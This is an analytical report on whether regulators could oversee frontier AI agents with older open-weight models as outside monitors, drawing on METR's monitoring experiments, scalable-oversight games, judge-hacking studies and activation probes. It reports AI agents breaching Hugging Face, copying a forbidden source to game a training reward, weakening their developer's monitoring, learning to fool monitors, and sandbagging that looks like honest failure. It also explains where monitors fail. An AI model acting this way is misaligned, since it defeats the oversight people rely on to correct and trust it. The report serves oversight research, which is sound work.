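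Cybersecurity deserves separate attention because of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found that it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but the longer lag is arguably more relevant to monitoring, since the agents being monitored also work through long chains of actions.

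UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models had gained ground. It is less clear whether they have kept gaining. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. Three months later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. It gives a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so cybersecurity may not be a special case.

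The lag could grow. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American developers are making their models harder to imitate. This is a forecast, and DeepSeek is already trying to move to Chinese chips. But an oversight scheme that works only if the lag stays at four months would be fragile.

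### From a lag to a capability gap

All these figures compare publicly available models. Developers also use models internally before release, and never release some of them. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since the index includes only models with enough public test results. An outsider's monitor would therefore be further behind a company's internal agents than the published lags, and outsiders have no reliable figure for how much further.

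Developers can also release a model's weights after they launch the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

The outsider then has to vet the model. Government testers can assess models quickly. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. But those assessments mainly covered what the models could do and what they would refuse. To vet a monitor, an agency would also have to measure its catch rate on transcripts with known misbehaviour, choose a threshold and check whether it treats some agents too leniently. The example below allows three months for this, but that figure is only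 illustrative because no agency appears to have vetted a model as a monitor.

Once in service, the monitor stays the same while the agents improve. A simple formula combines these delays:

R = 2^((*g* + *v* + *s*) / *D*)

R is the agent's time horizon divided by the monitor's. The open-weight lag is *g*, the vetting time is *v*, the monitor's time in service is *s*, and *D* is the time the frontier's horizon takes to double, all in months. The formula works because a model that trails a steadily doubling frontier by *D* months has half the frontier's horizon, and one that trails by 2*D* has a quarter.

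Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides a check on the formula. Mozilla uses METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With these values, no vetting and no time in service, the formula gives a ratio of 1.74, the same as Mozilla's figure. For cyber tasks, a Lyptus Research study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Values of four and seven months for *D* allow for faster and slower progress than this.

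With *g* = 4 and *v* = 3, the ratio grows as follows:

| Doubling time | First day in service | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| 5.5 months | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 11.0 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

If the length of tasks that frontier agents can manage doubles every four months, an agent can manage tasks 3.4 times as long as its monitor can on the monitor's first day, and 9.5 times as long six months later. Only experiments can show how much more misbehaviour a monitor misses as this ratio grows.

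After six months in service, the monitor is 13 months behind, and nine of those months come from vetting and service, which the regulator controls. If the regulator cut vetting to one month and replaced the monitor every three months, the ratio would peak at 4 instead of 9.5 at the fastest doubling time in the table. This would help more than waiting for open-weight models to catch up, but each new monitor needs its own threshold and tests, so the regulator would be vetting a model in one month out of every three. This schedule would also depend on a better open-weight model being available for each replacement.

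A starting lag of four months is probably too favourable, because Epoch's average uses the generous rule for ties and leaves out internal models, both of which make the lag look shorter. The average also includes days when the best open-weight model was already several weeks old, so the formula counts a little of the ageing twice, which has the opposite effect. With a lag of seven months, the upper end of Epoch's cyber estimate, and a doubling time of four months, the ratio would start at 5.7 and reach 16 after six months.

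The formula also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. Mozilla estimates that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems too optimistic, given the longer lags that other testers found on cyber tasks and the new obstacles facing Chinese developers.

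Nobody can measure the longest time horizons well, either. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, testers need enough tasks that it completes and enough that it fails, but tasks that take a skilled person several days are expensive to write and time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks available, testers know its horizon is long but can't measure it reliably.

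Frontier agents have probably passed this 16-hour limit. Mozilla gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The frontier would have reached 16 hours less than two months later if horizons double every four months, and less than three months later if they double every seven. So R is an extrapolation for today's agents. The true ratio is higher than the formula gives if progress has sped up since the last good measurement, and lower if it has slowed.

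A regulator could at least calculate a minimum for the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's. If its monitor has a measured horizon of four hours and the agent's is at least 16 hours, the ratio is at least 4. This would be enough to reject a monitor that is plainly too weak, but not to approve one.

### Where the models come from

Chinese companies led the open-weight field for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In Epoch's May table, China's Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released the previous August. A Western regulator that wanted the smallest capability gap would probably have had to choose a Chinese monitor.

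If the regulator hosts the model itself, it doesn't need to worry much about transcripts leaking to China. A harder problem is that a developer could in principle train a model to overlook certain conduct, and this is not easy to discover even with the weights. The problem extends beyond Chinese models. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Existing government assessments would not settle the matter either. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers its capabilities, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, in which text in an email or document tries to redirect the model.

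The hijacking results matter because a monitor reads text the agent has written. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American ones.

The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work, which means training its own models to imitate Anthropic's. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, its Kimi model might share some of the blind spots of the Anthropic agents it was assigned to monitor.

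Western alternatives improved in the autumn. Nvidia and the American company Reflection released new open-weight models in October. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November, the same week that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

To see what it would give up by choosing one of these, a regulator has to compare scores from the same version of an index. Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June, but Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in between, partly to stop developers from training on the test. The scores therefore do not show that Moonshot's newer model is worse than Z.ai's older one, and the gap between the best Chinese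 and American models has not necessarily doubled from 9 points to 18.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, makes a fairer comparison because he measured both sides the same way. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. A regulator that chose Ergo over Kimi would therefore accept about 2.8 more months of lag. In the formula, the extra lag multiplies the ratio of time horizons by 1.6 if the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, and by 1.3 if it doubles every seven.

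That lag matters, but it is slightly shorter than the three months allowed for vetting. If an American developer let the regulator inspect its training data, and the regulator could then approve the model in a week or two, most of the disadvantage would disappear. An American monitor would also be easier to defend politically, because an American AI company would have an obvious complaint if its government required it to hand its internal transcripts to a Chinese model, wherever that model ran.

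The regulator could also use a Chinese and an American model side by side and review any run that either one flagged. A hidden flaw in one model would then matter less, although the pair would raise more false alarms than either model alone. Computing costs need not rule this out. UK AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

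### Is it easier to monitor than to act?

Someone who favours open-weight monitors could reply that these lags measure the wrong ability. Benchmarks and time horizons measure how well a model carries out tasks, while a monitor only has to recognise that something is wrong. A model that cannot break into a server might still notice that an agent had copied a file of passwords. The monitor also has the advantage of reading the transcript afterwards, when the results of each action are visible.

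The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. The model was evidently of some use against agents from a leading developer. But this is one incident, and a break-in leaves traces that quiet sabotage of a research project might not.

CAISI's results help show where the reply is strongest. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 95%. The models were within a point of each other on two of the three mathematics tests, though scores that high leave little room for differences. On building a working attack on a web browser's code, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. An open-weight monitor may therefore lose little if its work is like answering a difficult question about a short passage,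 but it will probably lose much more if it has to follow hours of engineering and spot a subtle flaw. METR's finding that models with longer time horizons make better monitors is also evidence against the idea that capability hardly matters.

Specialised training might narrow the gap. Open-weight models suit this because anyone with the weights can retrain them, and companies already build narrow models for related work. Perplexity has released models that make quick yes-or-no decisions for routing and screening, according to PYMNTS, and Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. These examples make it plausible that a weaker model could do well at one job, but none of them involved reading a more capable agent's transcripts to find misbehaviour.

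The training would need examples of how frontier agents misbehave, and developers hold most of those. It would also take time. If frontier agents' time horizons double every four months, a month of extra training raises the ratio of their time horizon to the monitor's by 19%, so the training has to improve the monitor enough to more than offset that increase. Vetting the model before training it wouldn't avoid the delay, because the retrained model would behave differently and the regulator would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

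## How much does detection fall when the agent is more capable than the monitor?

Detection seems to fall as the capability gap widens, at least when the monitor cannot read the agent's reasoning. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much it falls for a given gap. The size of the drop depends heavily on what the monitor is looking for and what it can read, and most experiments used models that are now old.

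### METR's experiment

The most direct evidence comes from METR's January 2026 study, which paired many agents with many monitors. METR gave each agent a main task and a hidden side task, and told it to finish both without alerting the monitor. METR told the monitor only about the main task and asked it to look for unrelated activity.

METR used six main tasks from its collection of software tasks. The shortest, looking up an election result on Wikipedia, takes a person about two minutes. The longest is a machine-learning exercise. METR gives its length as eight hours in the task list but writes in the text that the tasks take four hours at most. Three of the six are levels of the same puzzle, in which the agent has to get a password out of a small model. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list, which takes a person about ten seconds, to a two-hour mathematical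 puzzle. A few of the side tasks were harmful, such as installing software with a known security hole.

METR fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% for every pairing and counted uncaught runs, in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it.

Longer time horizons made monitors better and agents harder to catch. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the share that monitors missed tended to rise with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's (R in the lag formula). So an outsider's lag probably reduces detection somewhat, and replacing an ageing monitor should recover some of the loss.

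METR reports only a correlation, though, and its measurements are too noisy to reliably estimate how much detection falls as R rises from 3.4 to 9.5. Even with 120 innocent runs, the six most suspicious-looking ones set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the worst cases, the 95% confidence interval for a pairing was about 50 percentage points wide.

The uncaught share also depends on how often an agent completes its side tasks, as well as how often it escapes notice. Suppose a monitor catches half of all completed side tasks. An agent that completes 60% of its side tasks leaves 30% of its runs uncaught, and an agent that completes 90% leaves 45%, although the monitor is equally good against both. Differences in completion rates may explain some of METR's trend. Even GPT-5, the most capable agent in the study, failed 9% of its side tasks, and OpenAI's o3-pro often refused the harmful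 ones. METR also published results for completed side tasks only, which are a better guide to detection.

METR looked for a link between how long a task was and how easy it was to monitor, but found nothing convincing. It attributes this partly to the small number of tasks. It had also timed people on only two of the fifteen tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

### What the monitor gets to read

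Letting monitors read the agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but only from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures include METR's correction of 23 July 2026. The post's opening summary still gives the older effect for GPT-5, which was more than 50 percentage points.

The corrected effect is still big. When monitors could read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of its completed side tasks that they missed fell from 48% to 20%, with no improvement in the monitors. METR offers two possible reasons for the smaller effect with Claude. It had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and monitors already caught Claude often without seeing its reasoning. The two agents' figures also cover different sets of runs, so they are not directly comparable. METR used only OpenAI monitors to read GPT-5's reasoning, so the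 80% detection rate does not show how an open-weight monitor would have done.

A long transcript may not fit in a weak monitor's context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once. Older models tend to have shorter windows. Transcripts exceeded the limit in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, but in fewer than 4% for each of the other monitors. METR gave each of these runs a suspicion score of zero, so the monitor missed whatever the agent had done. Most of these failures involved transcripts that included reasoning, which makes them longer, so the extra information could worsen a weak monitor's results.

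The effect of the capability gap on monitors that can read the agent's reasoning remains unclear for now. METR had less data for these pairings and found a more complicated pattern, which it says might change significantly once the weakest monitors can read entire transcripts. It plans to make that possible by splitting long transcripts into pieces.

A very small model can at least raise accurate alerts about a much larger one if it can read the larger model's reasoning. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) simulated negotiations over a used car and instructed the AI seller to keep quiet about a failing transmission. A monitor with two billion parameters compared the seller's reasoning with its messages. The researchers checked 20 alerts for each seller. The monitor was right in 18 for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and 19 for Kimi K2.6. It was right in only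 13 for a seller as small as itself, whose conversations were sometimes incoherent.

But Coffey and colleagues checked only the monitor's alerts, so they can't say how many deceptions it missed. It flagged 179 deceptions in 100 negotiations by the smallest seller model, and between 83 and 108 per 100 by the larger ones. The larger models may have deceived the buyer less often, but the researchers think it's also possible that the monitor couldn't follow their longer reasoning. A regulator couldn't tell which from the accuracy of the alerts alone.

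Some misbehaviour barely shows in the transcript. Most of the side tasks that GPT-5 missed as a monitor in METR's tests needed almost no visible action, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch such cases without seeing the agent's reasoning.

There is a mathematical limit behind this. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that guesses scores 50%. For any monitor that reads one transcript at a time, however capable it is,

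balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of innocent runs differ statistically from those of misbehaving runs. It is 0 if the two kinds of transcript are statistically identical and 1 if no transcript could belong to both. If TV is 0.4, the highest score a monitor can reach is 70%, however capable it is.

This limit matters for an agent that deliberately performs badly on a test. Its transcript may look just like that of an agent that tried and failed, and the difference might appear only if someone ran the agent again under other conditions. In Xu's experiments on leaks of one customer's data to another, monitors scored 50.4% when they had to imagine a second run and 90.0% when they had a real one and a rule for comparing the two. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites a similar result from TRACE, a test of how well models detect cheating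 on coding tasks. The best model's score rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare runs. A regulator may therefore gain more from being able to ask for reruns than from getting a newer monitor.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

METR's study tests one kind of hidden activity. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally how oversight changes with the capability gap. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to defeat it, and rates both players with Elo scores, as in chess.

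If the overseer's score is *M* and the opponent's is *A*, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *M*) / 400))

If the scores are equal, the overseer has an even chance. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. The overseer's chance is about 24% when the gap is 200 points and about 1% when it is 800.

These scores measure skill at one game, and a model that is 400 points better in general ability may not be 400 points better at that game. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

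They connect general ability to skill at a game with a line in three parts. Below a certain level of general ability, *g*₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level, *g*₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. In between, skill rises steadily:

skill = starting skill + α(*g* − *g*₁)

Here *g* is general ability and α is the slope, the number of points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability. The researchers first tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the results roughly followed the three-part line.

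Because the slope differs between tasks, the same capability gap can greatly reduce the overseer's chances in one task and have no effect in another. Suppose the overseer and its opponent start level, and the opponent then gains 400 points of general ability. With a slope of 1, the opponent also gains 400 points at the game, and the overseer wins about 9% of the time. With a slope of ¼, the opponent gains only 100 points at the game, and the overseer wins 36% of the time. With a slope of zero, the overseer's chances don't change.

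### Why the task matters so much

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models on four games and found very different slopes. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher, allowing for a chain of several overseers where that would help.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
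|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | The opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | The overseer | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for Debate is less than two points better than chance, since a judge that picked a side at random would win half the time. In the other games, a player that acted at random would almost never win, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

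In Wargames, the overseers improved as their general ability rose, while the opponents barely did. The estimate is still the lowest of the four, presumably because the opponents started so far ahead. The outcome depends on both the starting gap and how quickly each side improves, so a regulator can't tell whether its monitor is good enough just from knowing that better models make better monitors.

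Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a monitor's ordinary work, since the overseer inspects something another model made. It is also the game in which the opponent gained more from general ability. The 10.0% result is less alarming than it looks, because even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The tested models' ratings spanned only 274 points, so all the estimates at 400 points extend the fitted lines beyond the data.

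Overseers were about as likely to spot a working fault whichever model had written it. Stronger models won more often because more of their faults worked. METR's uncaught share could likewise rise because agents succeed more often or because they become harder to detect. A regulator should worry about both, but a more perceptive monitor is the remedy only for the second.

The game also leaves out false alarms. As the paper describes it, the overseer judges only programs that contain a fault, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would always win. METR's study fixes the false-alarm rate, so it models real monitoring better in this respect, though it covers fewer kinds of task.

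Changing the task can make up for some of a monitor's weakness. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that when language models judged whether agents had been deceptive, their accuracy dropped as the agents got larger, and smaller judges did notably worse. It also tests a method in which the model extracts individual facts from the transcript and a conventional program handles the logic. With this method, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, and a judge with 7 billion parameters did well on agents with 72 billion. The method should work best where someone can state precisely what counts as a violation.

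Clearer instructions can also help. In one of Xu's tests, an assistant gave a user the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy. In a separate comparison, telling models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. More capable models were not detectably better at the original task, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

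For this kind of leak, a regulator might improve detection more by adding one sentence to the monitor's instructions than by using a model several months newer. But the regulator has to know what to ask for. An instruction to look for a blood group in the address field will not help detect a form of sabotage that nobody has thought of.

### Chains of overseers

When the capability gap is too large for one overseer, several overseers might each handle a small part of it. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, until the chain reaches the model that people want to control.

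Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. In the plain Elo case, with a gap of 400 points and no advantage to either side, one overseer facing the whole gap wins 9% of the time. A chain of two overseers, each facing 200 points, does worse, because each wins 24% of the time but both win only 6% of the time.

Now suppose the task favours the overseer, giving it a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, and both roles have a slope of 1. A single overseer then has an even chance against an opponent 400 points stronger. With two steps, each overseer wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A third step lowers this to 56%, because it adds another opportunity to fail. A chain can help far more when the gap and the advantage are larger. In some of the paper's simulations, it raised the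 chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

So chains make oversight safer only when the task already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the overseer has no advantage at equal ability and the slopes are equal. A regulator would therefore need to show that monitoring favours the monitor before relying on a chain, and the results from the four games are inconsistent on this point.

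The calculation also treats each step as independent. If successive models come from the same developer or learned from similar data, they may share a weakness that makes a failure at one step more likely to be followed by a failure at the next. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and did not test whether a successfully overseen model would itself oversee reliably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies the same problem across the field, where no one has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing.

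### The gap or the monitor's own ability?

Time-horizon ratios and Elo gaps both measure the monitor's ability relative to the agent's. The monitor's absolute ability may matter more. If so, a monitor that is good enough for the job could stay useful for some time after agents become more capable than it.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by training small models on school mathematics problems and rewarding them when a judge model accepted their answers. Over time, the judges accepted more wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69). The capability gap between judge and model was more weakly correlated with how much the judge was fooled (−0.30), and the data were consistent with no relationship. In one comparison, the judge with the larger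 lead over the model it was judging was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, and acknowledges that these are too few to settle the question. Only one combination had a judge smaller than the model it judged, whereas a regulator's monitor would probably be weaker than the agent. That combination showed no sign of an effect from the gap.

His results give a regulator a good reason not to choose a monitor by size. He tested three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different model families. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose 37% of the way from its starting level to 100% for the best judge, and 85% of the way for the worst.

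In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge grade mathematics answers from a stronger Gemini model, which learned from the grades. The stronger model's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell because the judge was accepting more wrong answers. This happened sooner with a weaker judge.

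A monitor can therefore become less effective without changing, if agents learn from its verdicts. This can happen even when the monitor is much larger than the agent. METR reports that a model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o, which by one estimate has about 200 billion, after training directly against it. A regulator would have good reason to require developers to keep its monitor's scores out of training.

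The monitor's capability still matters under both explanations. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports that a more capable monitor is better at distinguishing agents that cheated from agents that honestly failed. That would save reviewers a lot of work, since a weak monitor could flag every honest failure as cheating.

A weak judge can also do better if another model points out possible mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained their stronger model to criticise answers as well as produce them, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The stronger model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because long ones swayed the judge too easily.

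In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the idea on more recent models and without any training. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6's answers to visual logic puzzles. Working alone, Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of these puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%. The judge scored 15.7 points higher when it also heard a critic than when it heard only the answering model's defence of its own work, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

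A critic helped in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. In the successful pairings, most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted, which is closest to what a regulator wants from a monitor. But the critic was the stronger model, so an outsider would need access to a model stronger than its own monitor.

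### What carries over to current agents

METR's pairings ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, so they almost certainly include ratios as large as those an outsider would face. But frontier agents can now do much longer tasks than GPT-5 could, and a ratio of four between two recent models may not have the same effect as a ratio of four between two old ones. The recent monitor might be good enough to notice most things, as the top of the three-part line would suggest, or it might miss more because the transcripts are longer. Engels and colleagues used even older models, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o.

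METR's agents also had no special training in concealment, which METR thinks could improve their performance substantially, and most of them behaved quite conspicuously. Monitors would therefore probably catch an agent less often if it was trying to deceive its overseers and was good at it. METR had done little to optimize its monitors, too. Better instructions and split transcripts would raise the catch rates somewhat, but nobody knows whether monitors or agents would gain more from such improvements.

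The results may be a better guide to agents that cause trouble unintentionally, like most of those that Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged, because such agents have little reason to hide what they did. A monitor several months behind the frontier could plausibly catch many of them. A regulator concerned mostly with deliberate deception should expect less from such a monitor.

The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning may last for a while. OpenAI tested whether models could control what appeared in their reasoning traces and found that the models were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but more training after the initial stage and longer thinking both made models worse at this. That is encouraging because developers are using more of both. Outsiders benefit only if the developer gives them the traces, and a summary might be much less useful, as METR's results for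 Claude suggest.

METR hopes eventually to work out how much weaker than the agent a monitor can safely be, but it has not yet published a figure. In the meantime, a regulator could run its candidate monitor and the developer's own monitor on the same transcripts from current agents, including some with known misbehaviour, and compare how much of that misbehaviour each catches at the same false-alarm rate.

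That false-alarm rate would have to be far below METR's 5%, and the stricter threshold might lower a weak monitor's catch rate more than a strong one's. Measuring the difference would take a lot of data. METR's threshold was based on the top six of 120 innocent runs, and a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would need 6,000 innocent runs to be based on six.

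## What must a developer reveal for an outside monitor to work?

A designated monitor needs complete transcripts, including tool calls and preferably the agent's raw reasoning. Its operator also needs a way to check that no agent runs are missing. Network and system logs help settle doubtful cases. Readings of the agent's internal activations would also help, but an outsider can probably manage without them for now, because OpenAI doesn't use them to screen two of its most sensitive kinds of work.

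### From final outputs to internal activations

An agent's final outputs (the answers, files or programs it delivers) are the easiest thing for a developer to share. Customers already see them for released models, and an outside tester can collect them through an API. A developer has more reason to withhold the outputs of its in-house agents because they may contain unreleased research.

A monitor can't learn much from outputs alone. *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July break-in, describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. A monitor that read only the finished library would have found nothing wrong with it.

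Tool calls and their results would have shown the copying, because they record the commands an agent runs and the output. Only a developer's own staff and a few invited evaluators can read these records for its in-house agents. The records contain source code and sometimes passwords, and those from released products contain customers' data.

Customer privacy limits even OpenAI's own monitoring. Diario TI reports that OpenAI keeps its promises to some customers not to retain their data, which can leave its monitors with less context. The monitoring also covers only one of two interfaces that customers' software can use to reach the models. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases from customers. A regulator could therefore more easily start with a developer's internal agents, since monitoring them raises concerns about trade secrets but few about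 customers' privacy.

Reasoning traces can show why an agent did something, such as whether it deleted a folder to tidy up or to destroy evidence. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% in METR's tests. METR had an agreement that gave it the raw traces. Outsiders without such an agreement often get a summary at best, which may leave out the one odd sentence that a monitor needed.

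Developers guard raw traces partly because a rival could train its own model on them. A regulator could reduce this risk by running its monitor on a machine on the developer's premises and taking away only the scores and flagged passages. The developer would then have physical control of the machine, so the regulator would need a way to detect tampering.

Network and system logs record what the computers did, regardless of what the agent wrote. Normally only the developer's security staff see them, because the full logs would show an attacker the layout of the company's network. A regulator could ask for less, such as a list of outgoing connections from an agent's working environment. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in the two October cases that Reuters reported, which is a good reason to collect logs on systems that agents cannot alter.

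Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the simplest way to use them. Researchers collect examples of good and bad behaviour, record the activations at one layer of the model's network, and fit a standard statistical classifier:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

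Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds a weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. Fitting the classifier means choosing *w* and *b* so that bad examples score near 1 and good ones near 0. The model computes *h* anyway, so each check takes very little extra computation. Activations also contain information that the model's outputs lack, so a probe might detect something that the agent never writes down.

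An outsider can't build such a probe alone. The weights in *w* match the numbers inside one model, so a probe trained on an open-weight model generally won't work on someone else's agent. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this a structural asymmetry between the developers of closed models and everyone else.

Exporting the activations would also be awkward. OpenAI's probes read them at every token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. If a probe reads 10,000 activations per token and each takes two bytes to store, a run of a million tokens would produce 20 gigabytes of activations, compared with about 4 megabytes of text. A developer might also fear that a large collection of activations would help a rival imitate its model.

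The outsider could write the labelled examples, and the developer could train the probe on them and return its scores. If the outsider withheld some examples, it could later insert them into the agent's work to test whether the probe reacted.

It isn't clear yet how much outsiders lose without activations. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes in practice, followed by a language model that examines what they flag. But those probes look for people misusing a model, for example to plan a cyber attack, not for agents misbehaving on their own. OpenAI uses probes to look for misaligned agents, but it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

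### How much of OpenAI's system could an outsider run?

The system OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 uses nearly all of this evidence. An outsider could run much of the system without the agent's weights or live access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

| Layer | What it examines | Could an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The agent's internal activations | No, unless the developer computes the scores |
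| Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Yes, with transcripts that include the reasoning |
| Investigative agent | The agent's whole history, with code run in isolation to test the evidence | Mostly, if it also gets the relevant files and the purpose of the task |
| Automated investigation | The transcript compared with network logs, system data and past incidents | Only after the fact, from exported logs |
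| Human response | The evidence and the affected systems | It could read the alerts but not stop the run |

OpenAI doesn't use the probes on frontier training or internal Codex traffic. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would raise too many alarms. For these workloads, OpenAI's monitoring starts from the transcript, as an outsider's would.

For other work, the random 5% sample of unflagged activity does little to catch any single bad run, since a run that the probes miss has a 95% chance of escaping the sample too. It is more useful against misbehaviour that recurs. If the probes miss *k* similar runs, and OpenAI samples each run independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewing model is

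1 − 0.95^*k*

That is 51% for 14 runs and 90% for 45, although the reviewing model still has to detect the problem. An outsider with too little computing power to read everything could use the same method, but it would have to draw the sample itself, because the developer could leave out embarrassing runs.

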